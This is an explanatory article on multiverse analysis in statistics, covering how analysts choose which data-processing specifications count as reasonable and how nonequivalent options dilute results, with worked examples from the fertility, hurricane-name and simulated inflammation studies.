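# Who decides which specifications count as reasonable in a multiverse analysis

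## What a multiverse analysis is and where judgment enters

A multiverse analysis shows how far a statistical result depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst runs every version of the analysis that seems reasonable on the same data set and reports all the results together. The name dates from 2016 and comes from psychology, although economists had been running related checks for decades. Researchers now also use the method in sociology, neuroscience and finance.

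Raw data are rarely ready for a statistical test. In a survey, some people skip questions, a few give answers that look impossible, and others click through in two minutes. Before calculating anything, someone has to decide how to handle each of these cases, which variables to use, which statistical model to fit and how to work out the margin of error. Many of these decisions have several defensible answers and no strong theory for choosing between them. If a paper reports only one combination of choices, readers can't tell whether similar combinations would give the same result, or whether the author tried one analysis or tried fifteen and kept the one that worked. Results do vary in practice. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), analysts independently re-analysed claims from 100 published studies, and 34% of the re-analyses gave the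 original result within a set tolerance.

### The terms, and a small example

Take a researcher who has survey data on several hundred students and wants to know whether those who sleep longer get better exam marks. The estimand is the exact quantity the researcher is after, say the average difference in marks that goes with one extra hour of sleep a night. Each decision with more than one possible answer is a fork, and the possible answers are its options. Suppose there are three forks:

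- Missing data, with two options: drop students with incomplete answers, or fill the gaps with statistical estimates.
- Outliers, with three options: keep every value, delete values far from the average, or pull extreme values in to a fixed limit.
- Exclusions, with four options: exclude nobody, exclude students who failed an attention check, exclude students who finished implausibly fast, or exclude both groups.

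One complete path, such as "fill the gaps, keep every value, exclude nobody", is a specification. All the specifications that the researcher admits form the specification set. Here the set has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 members, and it grows fast, because every new fork multiplies the total. Götz, Sarma and O'Boyle (2024), in *The multiverse of universes*, give the case of three forks with four options each, which already makes 64 specifications. Five such forks make 1,024. (The vocabulary varies from author to author: a fork may appear as a "decision node" or a "parameter", a specification as a "pipeline" or a "universe".)

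A common way to summarise the 24 results is the support share, the share of specifications that give a result in the claimed direction and pass a stated significance threshold. The threshold applies to the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. If longer sleep goes with better marks in 15 of the 24 specifications, with a p-value below 0.05 in each, the support share is 15/24, or 62.5%.

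Every specification has equal weight in that fraction, whether its author thinks it excellent or barely tolerable. Each outlier rule appears in 8 of the 24 specifications, so judging one rule unreasonable removes a third of the set. If all eight of those specifications are among the 15 supportive ones, the support share drops from 15/24 to 7/16, or 44%, even though the data and the individual results have not changed.

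### The fertility study

Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced the method in 2016 by re-analysing data that Durante, Rae and Griskevicius had published in 2013. Durante and her colleagues had surveyed two groups of women, 275 in the first survey and 502 in the second, to study whether fertility affects religiosity and political attitudes. They found that single women were less religious in the fertile part of the menstrual cycle and that women in relationships were more religious, with a p-value of 0.012 in the first survey and 0.004 in the second. In the second survey, they also found similar patterns in social attitudes, voting preference and willingness to donate to a presidential candidate.

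Steegen and colleagues identified five choices that the original researchers had made in preparing these data: which days of the cycle count as fertile (for which they listed five options), how to estimate when the next period begins, who counts as single, whether to keep women with irregular cycles, and whether to keep women who were unsure of their dates. Crossing all the options gave 180 versions of the first data set and 270 of the second. Removing combinations that contradicted themselves left 120 and 210. Steegen and colleagues then ran the same statistical test as the original study on every version.

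For religiosity in the first survey, 7 of the 120 data sets gave a p-value below 0.05, and the other p-values ranged up to 1. In the second survey, 88 of 210 did, or 42%. The share was 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting and 57% for donations. These figures do not refute the original claims, because a non-significant result indicates uncertainty and does not prove that an effect is absent. They do make the published p-value of 0.012 look atypical.

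The re-analysis also traced some of the problem to the wording of the relationship question. One answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. The result for social attitudes was nearly always significant when the analyst counted these women as single, and never significant when the analyst counted them as in a relationship. A better-worded question would have made this choice unnecessary.

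Steegen and colleagues took most of their options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, reasoning that Durante's team would then be likely to accept them. They acknowledged that listing the options is subjective and that Durante's own list might have been different.

### Specification curves

A related method, specification curve analysis, appeared at about the same time. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, admit specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. Their method differs from that of Steegen and colleagues mainly in what it does with the results. Steegen and colleagues drew histograms and grids of p-values. A specification curve plots the estimated effects from smallest to largest, and a panel underneath marks which options produced each one, so readers can see which choices cluster at the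 extremes.

The second difference is a joint test of the whole set. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They ran 1,728 specifications, of which 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction and 37 were significant. They then shuffled the names among the storms, which breaks any link between name and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications to see what chance alone would produce. They did this 500 times. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffled data sets, which gives a joint p-value of 0.85.

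Even the near-unanimity in direction was not statistically significant (joint p = 0.156). The specifications all use the same storms, so their estimates tend to point the same way even when there is no effect, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than 1,704 independent confirmations would be. The test accounts for this dependence, but it cannot correct for a poorly chosen set of specifications, because each shuffled run repeats the ones the analyst chose.

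### What someone must decide before anything runs

Both methods therefore depend on judgments that can't be calculated. Someone has to choose the question, which analytic decisions to vary, which options to include for each, which decisions to hold fixed, and the method of inference.

Defining the question takes judgment, because a question in ordinary language usually covers several estimands. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used a well-known data set on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They fixed the estimand in advance as an adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. Otherwise, one analyst might have reported that difference and another an odds ratio, and the two would have seemed to disagree when they were measuring different things. A multiverse analysis of a published paper also requires deciding which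 of the paper's many results to treat as the main claim.

The analyst then identifies the forks, which are the decisions that could have gone another way. An analyst can vary only the decisions that somebody has noticed, and many go unnoticed. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-analysed a study of how much news outlets around the world write about China. They pointed out that the original researchers may have made some choices implicitly, by leaving the statistical software at its default settings. Linde and colleagues picked six forks that they thought could plausibly have gone another way, which produced 144 specifications, but another team might have picked different forks.

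Someone must then decide which options are reasonable, such as whether it is acceptable to delete the most extreme 1% of values, or even the most extreme 5%. They must also judge combinations of options, as Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method. An aggressive outlier rule and a complicated model may each be defensible, but using both in a small sample may give unstable results.

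Any sizeable study has to hold some forks fixed. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used AI agents to re-analyse 324 papers and found that the median paper involved 26 forks with 215 options between them. A paper with 26 forks of eight options each would have about 3 × 10²³ specifications. So for each paper an agent varied only the four to eight forks it judged most consequential and set every other fork to a single option, typically the one used in the original paper. The median set varied six forks and contained 192 specifications. A support share from such a set carries no information about the twenty or so forks that were held fixed. Linde and colleagues, who favour small, selective sets because they take fewer resources, concede that picking the "important" decisions gives the researcher one more freedom to exploit.

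Finally, the method of inference determines the margin of error and therefore which results count as significant. Changing the method can considerably change the share of specifications that support a claim, even when the estimates stay the same. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) applied a similar procedure to ten papers from a management journal. For one paper, about 25% of 110 specifications supported the published claim under a standard method for grouped data, compared with 17% under a stricter method suited to data with few groups. The significance threshold also matters, and it varies between studies. Gao and Xiao required a p-value below 0.05 in this study and below 0.10 in the finance study.

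All of this should happen before the analyst computes any estimates. An analyst who decides later can leave out options that weaken the result, so Short and colleagues recommend registering the set of specifications in advance. They also note that choosing early doesn't fully prevent bias, because an experienced analyst can often guess which options will favour the desired answer.

### When a research agent decides

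Until recently, multiverse analyses were rare because they took so much labour. In one replication project that Gao and Xiao cite, human teams spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and checking its robustness. A research agent, meaning an AI system that plans, runs and reports an analysis with little human direction, needs much less time. For the ten management papers, agents worked for a median of 3.2 hours per paper, at a median cost of $56. In a pilot for the same study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents independently analyse one financial data set, revise their work after review, and then revise it again. This took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The human project they modelled it on took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work.

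The finance study covers 62,409 specifications. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents fitted and logged 4,392 specifications for a single question about immigration and welfare. Bertran and colleagues argue that when analyses are easy to run, showing how much a result depends on its specification can become routine, but anyone with a preferred conclusion also has many defensible results to choose from.

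Agents in these systems make judgments as well as run computations. In both of Gao and Xiao's studies, one agent lists the forks and options, and a second agent rules on which options are admissible, chooses which forks to vary, and fixes the method of inference. The second agent ruled on 69,189 options for the finance papers. A person who spent one minute checking each ruling would need about 1,150 hours, well over half a working year.

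## What makes a specification reasonable

Gao and Xiao's second agent needed a standard for deciding which of 69,189 options to admit, but researchers have not agreed on one. Linde and colleagues list published definitions of eight closely related methods, and only three include any test of quality. One requires the choices to be "reasonable", another requires the ingredients of the model to be "plausible", and the third, for specification curve analysis, sets the three conditions mentioned earlier. Researchers also use the word "reasonable" in at least four different senses.

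### Four meanings of the word

Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, treat options as reasonable alternatives when the choice between them is arbitrary. An analyst with strong grounds for every processing step would get one data set from the raw data, so a multiverse arises only when some of those grounds are missing. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), compares this condition to a flat prior, where the analyst would give every option the same chance of being right before seeing any results.

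That condition is strict, but equal weighting makes little sense without it. Steegen and colleagues suggest summarising a multiverse by its average p-value, which they interpret as the p-value of a hypothetical study that picked its specification at random. Picking at random is sensible only if no specification deserves preference, and a support share depends on the same assumption. Yet Steegen and colleagues don't apply the condition strictly. They accept that some researchers will prefer some options to others, and they want the set to include every plausible option, "not just the most plausible ones". Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask what "arbitrary" can then mean, and propose sorting options by whether they are equivalent, which the next section discusses.

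Simonsohn and colleagues set three less demanding conditions. A specification must be a sensible test of the hypothesis, the analyst must expect it to be statistically valid for the data, and it must not repeat another specification in the set. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that the 2020 version of the method also excludes "unambiguously inferior" options. An analyst can therefore mildly prefer one option and still include the other. Simonsohn and colleagues expect competent researchers to disagree about which specifications qualify. In 2015 they wrote that "only an expert, not an algorithm" could identify the set, although AI agents now apply their three conditions as a rubric.

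In a third sense, an option is reasonable if the original researchers might well have chosen it. Steegen and colleagues built their fertility set this way. Because Durante's team had sorted women into high- and low-fertility groups, Steegen and colleagues did so in every specification, even though they cited methodologists' criticism of splitting variables in two.

The fourth meaning of "reasonable" is customary. Short and colleagues call a specification "defensible" if its author could defend it to peer reviewers as the only analysis in the paper. The defence may rest on theory, convention, statistical logic or evidence that the method performs well. They observe that, in practice, researchers have mostly relied on precedent in the literature and agreement among experts. Precedent reflects the biases of the journals that supply it. If journals prefer significant results, a method that tends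 to produce them will appear more often in the literature, whatever its merits.

### The hurricane study, fork by fork

These meanings can mix within a single set. In the supplement to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson's *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), the hurricane set comes with a reason for nearly every option. The study under re-analysis, by Jung and colleagues (2014), proposed that people find a storm with a feminine name less threatening, take fewer precautions and die in greater numbers. The supplement lists these options:

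| Fork | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | Keep every storm; drop the deadliest; drop the two deadliest; drop those two and also the one, two or three costliest of the rest | 6 |
| Femininity of the name | Rating from 1 to 11; simply male or female | 2 |
| Statistical model | Negative binomial regression (a model for counts); linear regression on log(deaths + 1) | 2 |
| Damage | In dollars; as a logarithm | 2 |
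| Key prediction | The name matters more in more destructive storms (five versions); the name matters regardless of damage | 6 |
| Control variables | None; year; before or after 1979 | 3 |

Multiplied together, these make 864 specifications, half of the 1,728 that Simonsohn and colleagues report. The difference probably comes from the first row, which lists six outlier rules. Crossing all three rules for the deadliest storms (drop none, one or two) with all four for the costliest (drop none, one, two or three) gives 12, which brings the total to 1,728.

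Jung and colleagues dropped Hurricane Katrina, with 1,833 deaths, and Hurricane Audrey, with 416, after running the model with both storms included and finding that they made it fit poorly. Simonsohn and colleagues thought it was probably better to change the model than to discard valid data. They still included the original rule and added four more that discard storms, so they counted an option as reasonable even when they thought another was probably better.

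In choosing models, they considered both custom and validity, and custom was not always enough. They included linear regression on the logarithm of deaths, although a methodological paper had advised against taking logarithms of counts. They replied that this advice came from simulations in which the data followed a standard count model, an assumption an analyst might doubt. They also noted that a well-cited paper on disaster deaths had used the logarithm. But they left out the zero-inflated model, which treats whether anybody died and how many died as separate questions, even though some researchers on disaster deaths use it. The model needs variables that predict whether anybody died but not how many, and only about 10% of the storms had killed nobody.

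Jung and colleagues took their Atlantic hurricanes from one official list. Tropical storms also have gendered names and kill people, and including them would have more than doubled the sample. Simonsohn and colleagues called this kind of check "sensible and straightforward" but left it out of their demonstration because it was "somewhat unusual", as most researchers can't extend their data so easily. They therefore excluded it on the basis of custom, although it met their own three conditions for inclusion. Adding the storms might also have changed how many results were significant, since a larger sample usually narrows the margin of error.

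Among the 1,728 specifications that Simonsohn and colleagues ran, exactly which ones count as reasonable matters little. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranges from one fewer death to 12 more, with a median of 1.63 more, and only 37 of the results are significant. A defender of the claim would have to exclude at least 1,655 specifications before more than half of the remaining results were significant. Critics had already sent the journal four letters with conflicting objections. One called for an extra term combining damage with the storm's intensity, and another called for removing damage from the model. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that readers need not decide who was right, because even with the original storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice makes the effect non-significant.

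### Three hard cases

Many results are more sensitive than this one, and for those it matters which meaning of "reasonable" the analyst uses. The table applies the four meanings to three awkward kinds of option.

| Meaning of "reasonable" | Customary method with a known flaw | Sound method that nobody in the field uses | Two nearly identical outlier cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice | Out, if a better option exists | In; if clearly the best, it replaces the others | Both in |
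| Three conditions | Out, as invalid | In | One in, one out |
| What the authors might have done | In, if they would have used it | Out | Both in, if the authors have used both |
| Field custom | In | Out | Both in, if both are in use |

How much harm a flawed method does depends on the flaw and on how the results are summarized. Simonsohn and colleagues ran a simulation with Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, on data that violated its assumptions. The data contained no real effect, so a sound test would have given a significant result 5% of the time. Each of their five specifications did so more than 40% of the time. The joint test of all five stayed at or just above 5% because it takes its benchmark from resampled data rather than the model's own formula. A support share doesn't have this correction, so it would average over 40% in this simulation. The simulation covers only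 flaws in the margin of error. The joint test can also mislead if a method measures the wrong thing.

The wider sample of storms was a sound option that lacked precedent. In their second example, a field experiment on racial discrimination in hiring, Simonsohn and colleagues cared less about precedent. The original researchers had measured résumé quality in two main ways. Simonsohn and colleagues used 15, most of them variations they had constructed themselves. An analyst who kept to the original researchers' habits or to the field's custom would have missed most of these. Under Short and colleagues' definition, a new method can pass on statistical logic alone. But a diagram in their guide uses the test "could I expect to see it in a peer-reviewed journal", which a new method might well fail.

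Adding nearly identical options can change the support share because every specification has equal weight. In the earlier example of sleep and exam marks, 15 of 24 specifications supported the claim, and each of three outlier rules appeared in eight of them. Suppose all eight specifications that delete outliers supported the claim. The analyst then adds a second deletion rule with a slightly different cut-off, and it gives the same eight results. The support share rises from 15/24 (62.5%) to 23/32 (72%), although there is no new evidence for the claim.

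Simonsohn and colleagues illustrate redundancy with log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), of which an analyst needs only one, but they give no rule for how similar two specifications must be to count as redundant. The fertility set contains a less obvious pair. One of Durante's papers defined days 7 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and another defined days 6 to 14 as fertile, and their definitions of infertile days differed by a similarly small amount. Steegen and colleagues admitted both. These two definitions make up two fifths of the set, and they gave a significant result for religiosity in the second survey more often than the others did.

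The wording of two data-processing rules is a poor guide to how similar the resulting data sets are. Dropping a single hurricane can change the data substantially if that hurricane is Katrina. It is better to compare the processed data sets directly, using one of the numerical similarity measures that Short and colleagues recommend. An analyst can do this before estimating any effect.

### Reasonable for what purpose

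In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue that what makes a specification reasonable depends on why someone runs a multiverse. They distinguish three purposes: critique, persuasion and serious inference.

A critique examines whether the researchers behind a published study could easily have reached another conclusion. Its set of specifications should contain what those researchers might realistically have done, including flawed choices. It can even mix estimands, as long as researchers might plausibly have switched between them. Rohrer and colleagues place the fertility analysis, which Gelman helped carry out, in this category, as a post-mortem on one study. They say that a better way to learn about fertility and political attitudes would be to improve the measurements, for example by putting fertility on a continuous scale and following the women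 up to find out when their next period began. Readers of the 2016 paper could easily have taken a broader message from it, since it ended by recommending the approach as standard practice. Hullman recalls Gelman once saying that the inventors of multiverse analysis hadn't expected people to start doing it.

Rohrer had used a specification curve to persuade readers that birth order makes little difference to narrower personality traits such as risk taking. For one trait, positive reciprocity, about 10% of specifications gave a significant effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*. Her team compared that share with what chance would produce, using the same kind of shuffling test as in the hurricane study.

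A set of specifications meant to persuade a sceptic has to include the ones the sceptic would ask for, and the results have to be fairly clear-cut. Otherwise the sceptic can reject the set. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of Orben and Przybylski, who concluded in 2019 that the link between digital technology use and adolescent well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of the choices, ran their own specification curve on the same data sets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Authors can also leave out a multiverse that fails to support their case.

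Serious inference means using the multiverse to answer the research question itself, when nobody is sure how best to analyse the data. Every specification should target the same estimand and differ from the others only in arbitrary choices. A specification is not more reasonable because one research team habitually uses it. Reasonable specifications are hardest to identify in this kind of multiverse, because social scientists are often unsure which causal model is right and so can't tell which choices are arbitrary.

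In the fertility study, no single set of specifications could serve both critique and inference. A critique should include the split into high and low fertility, because Durante's team used it, but a serious estimate should avoid it. The estimate should include a continuous measure. The case for including that measure in the critique is weaker, because Durante's team reported one for only one of the six outcomes. Short and colleagues take a similar view. They would keep the full range of defensible methods to find out why results in a literature fail to replicate, but would narrow the set further to test a single effect.

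A single set of specifications can serve every purpose when the authors' habits, the field's custom and sound method agree. Where they differ, the resulting sets may still lead to the same conclusion. The hurricane results, for example, weaken the published claim and also give little encouragement to anyone trying to estimate the effect.

Stating the purpose doesn't settle which options belong in the multiverse, either. Two researchers who both want serious inference can still disagree about which measurements are equally valid. Hullman sees no reason to expect people to agree more easily on a multiverse than on a single analysis. She compares it to expecting a group to agree more easily on a twelve-course tasting menu than on a choice between cheese and pepperoni pizza. Authors who don't state the purpose in advance can also choose it after seeing the results.

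### What theory can settle

A precise theory would remove many of these disputes, because it would specify what to measure and what pattern to expect. Richter and Gendolla (2024), in *Theories and hypotheses*, argue that the choice of theory comes before every other choice in a multiverse, since it determines what researchers manipulate, measure and test. Their example is an experiment they published in 2008. Participants did a memory task at one of four levels of difficulty, the last labelled impossible, while the researchers measured effort through changes in the timing of the heartbeat. The theory they were testing predicts that effort rises with difficulty as long as success is possible and worth the trouble, and that people give up once it is not.

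The theory doesn't specify the level at which people give up or whether an easy task takes noticeably more effort than giving up. Combining the possible answers gives six meaningful predictions. The 2008 paper tested the prediction that people give up only at the impossible level and that the easy task takes about as little effort as giving up. The result was significant (p < 0.001). Richter and Gendolla then tested the other five predictions against the published results, and one of the five was significant.

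They present this as variation that a multiverse ought to show. But a support share of two in six would be misleading, because the predictions compete. If people give up at the impossible level, a test for effort that keeps rising there ought to fail. Researchers can use the theory to exclude such predictions once they settle the open points. The design of the experiment helps with one of these, since the hardest task was meant to be impossible.

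The hurricane hypothesis was looser. Jung and colleagues predicted that feminine names lead to more deaths, but they tested whether names matter more in costlier storms. Simonsohn and colleagues found both readings sensible, so their set included six versions of the key prediction. If the theory had been precise enough to allow only one version, the set would have had 288 specifications instead of 1,728.

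Weak theory matters most when the options it fails to rank give different results. Durante's papers contained five definitions of the fertile days, and Steegen and colleagues found no precise theory for choosing between them. Most specifications in the second survey show a significant effect on religiosity if the fertile window is days 6 to 14, but there is little evidence of any effect if it is days 9 to 17 and every other day is counted as infertile. They attribute the problem to "a gaping hole in theory or in measurement" and conclude that researchers without a good argument for one definition should reserve judgment.

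Registering the analysis in advance would not justify its choices, because an early choice can be just as arbitrary as a late one. Better measurement would help. Hormone tests can detect approaching ovulation, and Durante had used them in other studies. A clearer question about relationships would have reduced one set of specifications from 120 to 40 and the other from 210 to 70.

Researchers without a theory may fall back on custom and run every option they can find in the literature. Rohrer and colleagues say this is tempting with control variables, because it saves psychologists from stating what they think causes what. Simonsohn and colleagues never expected their method to settle disagreements about which analyses are valid. They wrote that the remedy is more or different theory, or better training, and that further data analysis will not help. Hullman thinks the issue will become more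 pressing now that an AI agent can easily build a multiverse from a published paper. She warns that without more thought about what to vary and how to interpret the results, researchers will get "comprehensive tests of whether results align with questionable heuristics at scale".

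## How nonequivalent specifications distort the overall picture

Running two equally good options at a fork shows how much an arbitrary choice matters. If one option is worse, its flaws also affect the results, and a summary such as the support share can't separate the two effects. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue that in many published multiverse analyses, the options differ in ways that an informed analyst could have predicted, and readers take the resulting scatter as a sign that the effect is fragile. They propose comparing the options at each fork in advance and putting only equivalent ones in the same set.

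### Three ways in which options differ

Some options measure the same thing better than others do, which Del Giudice and Gangestad call measurement nonequivalence. The validity of a measure is how closely it tracks what the researcher wants to measure. Its reliability is the share of its variation that is signal and not noise. Noise weakens a measure's correlation with everything else. If the other variable is free of error, then

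observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A true correlation of 0.20 therefore appears as about 0.18 when the reliability is 0.80, and as 0.07 when it is 0.14. In a sample of 300 people, the first would usually be statistically significant and the second usually would not, although the true correlation is the same.

Both reliabilities come from a real case, Orben and Przybylski's 2019 analysis of digital technology and adolescent well-being. One of their well-being questionnaires has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80. They also used single items and averages of various combinations of items. A standard formula gives the reliability of a shortened questionnaire. If the full version has k items and reliability R, a version with n items has reliability

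(n/k)R / (1 + (n/k − 1)R)

For one item out of 25, this is 0.032/0.232, or 0.14. For two items it is 0.24, and for four it is 0.39. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that the specification set included more than 15,000 shortened measures.

Averaging several measures usually helps, because their errors partly cancel. If four measures each correlate 0.60 with a trait, their average correlates 0.83 with it. So an analyst who tries each measure alone and in every combination should expect the larger combinations to give larger or more precise effects. Rae and colleagues did this in a 2019 study of children's gender identity, using five indicators such as toy and clothing preferences, and found roughly that pattern. Adding measures with no validity has the opposite effect. If two of the four measures are invalid, the average correlates only 0.55 with the trait, less than either valid measure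 alone.

Entering all the measures in one regression is even riskier. Each coefficient then reflects only the part of a measure that the others don't share, and the shared part is mostly the trait. In the supplement to their paper, Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that when an analyst enters five measures together, the validity of each falls from 0.80 to 0.42.

Del Giudice and Gangestad's main example of these mistakes comes from a dispute they were involved in. In a commentary on a study the two had co-authored, Stern and colleagues (2019) ran a multiverse analysis on whether women's preferences for men's bodies shift over the menstrual cycle, and found no robust evidence that they do. Stern and colleagues used five bodily cues of strength, such as the ratio of shoulders to hips. Only two of the five independently predicted how physically dominant the men looked to raters. Those two also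 predicted women's preferences better, and a composite of just the two gave even larger effects. Del Giudice and Gangestad had an obvious interest in dropping the other three cues, but readers can check their argument without trusting either side, because the dominance ratings provide a test of the cues that doesn't use the disputed result.

Options can also change the estimand, which is called effect nonequivalence. Stern and colleagues mixed tests of whether an effect depends on one other variable with tests of whether it depends on two. These are separate hypotheses, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to both. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the method, makes it a basic requirement that all specifications target the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Rohrer and colleagues cite Auspurg and Brüderl's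 (2021) re-analysis of the project in which many teams studied the football data on red cards. The results varied much less when Auspurg and Brüderl kept only the analyses that plausibly targeted the same estimand.

In the remaining category, power or precision nonequivalence, two specifications target the same effect but one has a wider margin of error. Stamos and colleagues (2020) studied social class and generosity with several exclusion rules, which left between 114 and 300 people in the sample. Other things being equal, the margin of error with 114 people is about 60% wider than with 300. The same estimate could then be significant under one rule and not under another, and a support share would show a disagreement even though the estimates agree. Palpacuer and colleagues (2019) ran 9,216 meta-analyses comparing two drugs, each including between five and 42 studies.

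These categories overlap, since a noisy measure also reduces precision. Del Giudice and Gangestad mention outlier criteria, variable transformations and the choice of statistical model as other areas where options may differ in quality.

### How dilution works

Suppose an analysis has five forks with two options each, and one option is clearly better at every fork. Only one of the 2⁵ = 32 specifications (3%) makes the better choice every time, so its result can change the support share by at most about 3 percentage points. With three options per fork, only one of 3⁵ = 243 specifications (0.4%) makes the best choice every time.

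These figures describe a bad case. If two of the three options were sound at each of the five forks, 32 of the 243 specifications (13%) would be sound throughout. And a poor option does harm only if it changes the result. But poor options multiply just as good ones do, so a few careless decisions can leave the sound specifications heavily outnumbered, and the larger set will look more thorough to readers. Del Giudice and Gangestad suspect that large sets also make the informative results harder to find, because people fall back on a median or an average.

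They worry that dilution hides real effects. It can also lend support to false ones if the poor specifications share a bias in their favour. For example, if most specifications fail to adjust for a common cause of two variables, a high share of the set could support a causal link that doesn't exist.

Rohrer and colleagues describe a proposal by Hall and colleagues (2022) that avoids the problem by treating every result in the set as possible, without treating the more frequent results as more probable. One sound result then matters as much as 31 poor ones. However, a single bad specification can greatly widen the range of possible results, so the analyst still has to find and remove it. Rohrer and colleagues also doubt that many readers will resist giving more weight to the more frequent results.

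### Equivalent, nonequivalent or uncertain

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort each fork into one of three types before deciding what to run.

In a Type E decision (principled equivalence), evidence and reasoning suggest that the options have similar validity, target the same effect and give similar precision. An analyst who is unsure whether the options are similar enough can simulate the consequences of their differences. Type E options can go into the same specification set, since any differences in the results should come from chance and quirks of the data.

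In a Type N decision (principled nonequivalence), there are good reasons to think some options are better than others. The analyst should normally drop the worse ones. If they are interesting for another reason, perhaps because they estimate a different effect, they belong in a separate analysis.

In a Type U (uncertainty) decision, the analyst can't say whether the options are equivalent, or suspects that they differ but can't tell which is better. For example, a researcher might have both a questionnaire and a behavioural observation of the same trait, with no evidence on which is more valid. As in a Type E decision, the analyst has no favourite. But the choice may well affect the conclusion, which a Type E choice shouldn't, and one of the answers may be wrong. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore want analysts to examine Type U options separately, in an openly exploratory way.

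This is stricter than Simonsohn and colleagues' rule for specification curves, which allows options of uncertain quality into the main set.

### The simulated study

To show what their rules do in practice, Del Giudice and Gangestad invented a study of inflammation and depression in 300 people. They generated the data themselves, so they knew the right answer. They set the estimand, the direct effect of inflammation on depression, at 0.20, which means that depression rises by 0.20 of a standard deviation when inflammation rises by one standard deviation. The imaginary researchers can't observe inflammation directly, but they have four biomarkers of it, three with a validity of 0.60 and one with a validity of only 0.20. Each biomarker also has three extreme values, which represent laboratory errors and unusual physical states.

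The researchers also have data on age, pain, fatigue and a genotype that promotes inflammation. Whether they should adjust for each covariate depends on its place in the causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which.

Age is a confounder because it affects both inflammation and depression. If the researchers ignore it, they will mistake some of its influence for an effect of inflammation, so they should adjust for it.

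Pain is a mediator because inflammation causes pain, which contributes to depression. If the researchers adjust for pain, they estimate the direct effect of inflammation on depression; otherwise, they estimate the total effect, which includes the route through pain. These are different estimands, and both are legitimate. Here the researchers want the direct effect, so they should adjust for pain.

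Fatigue is a collider because both variables under study, inflammation and depression, cause it. Adjusting for fatigue means comparing people who are equally tired. Among them, a person with little inflammation must be tired for some other reason, and depression is a likely one. Lower inflammation therefore goes with more depression in this comparison, even if inflammation does nothing to prevent depression. This negative association is an artifact of the adjustment, so the researchers should leave fatigue out.

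The genotype affects inflammation but has no direct effect on depression. Once the researchers have adjusted for age, also adjusting for the genotype causes no bias, but it removes some of the variation in inflammation and so may widen the margin of error.

Del Giudice and Gangestad first built a multiverse without asking any of these questions. They used 19 versions of the predictor: each of the four biomarkers alone, each biomarker adjusted for the other three, and all 11 possible composites. They crossed these with all 16 combinations of the four covariates and with four ways of treating outliers, which gives 19 × 16 × 4 = 1,216 specifications.

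Then they applied their own rules. They excluded single biomarkers as Type N because these are less valid than composites. The fourth biomarker hardly correlated with the other three or with the genotype, which suggested that it was a poor measure. But even if it were worthless, adding it to the composite would lower the validity by only about 0.06. They judged this difference small enough to count the three- and four-biomarker composites as Type E, and kept both. They required some treatment of outliers, because data of this kind often contain errors, and treated the three cut-offs as equivalent because each left between 283 and 289 people in the sample. They included age and pain in every specification and left out the genotype.

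They supposed that the researchers were unsure whether fatigue results from depression or contributes to it. If it contributes, it is a mediator, and a researcher who wants the direct effect should adjust for it. The two causal models imply the same pattern of correlations, so the researchers can't use the data to choose between them. This Type U decision led to two separate sets of six specifications (two composites times three cut-offs).

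| Set | Specifications | Range of estimates | Median estimate | Significant | Median p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,216 | −0.16 to 0.25 | 0.01 | 27% | 0.194 |
| Fatigue as collider, left out | 6 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.15 | 6 of 6 | 0.012 |
| Fatigue as mediator, adjusted for | 6 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 of 6 | 0.733 |

Anyone who relied on the full set would conclude that inflammation has no effect. The support share would be lower than 27%, since some of the significant estimates were negative. The set that matches the true causal model gives the right sign every time. Its median is 0.15 instead of 0.20 because the biomarkers are imperfect. The composite of the three good ones has a validity of about 0.79, and 0.20 × 0.79 is about 0.16.

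The two small sets differ only in whether the specifications include fatigue, and including it moves the median estimate from 0.15 to −0.02. A careful reader would probably have identified fatigue as the source of the difference from a specification curve of the full set, because specifications with fatigue tended to give negative estimates. But the reader would still have needed a causal argument to know whether to believe the specifications with fatigue or those without it.

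The second small set is as consistent as the first, but its answer is wrong. Six specifications that share a mistaken assumption will agree, so agreement within a pruned set shows only that the remaining choices don't matter much. Del Giudice and Gangestad urge readers to resist the intuition that six specifications are too few. That is fair up to a point, but the first set gave the right answer only because its causal model was the one that generated the data.

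Another possible remedy for dilution, proposed by Slez in 2019, is to keep all the specifications and weight them by how well they fit the data. Young objected that a single model received 94% of the weight in Slez's own example, as Okubo (2026) recounts in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*. The simulated study suggests that weighting by fit would also favour the specifications that include the collider, fatigue. Fatigue has a correlation of 0.65 with depression, the highest of any variable in the data, so a model that includes it will tend to fit better.

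### Should covariates vary at all?

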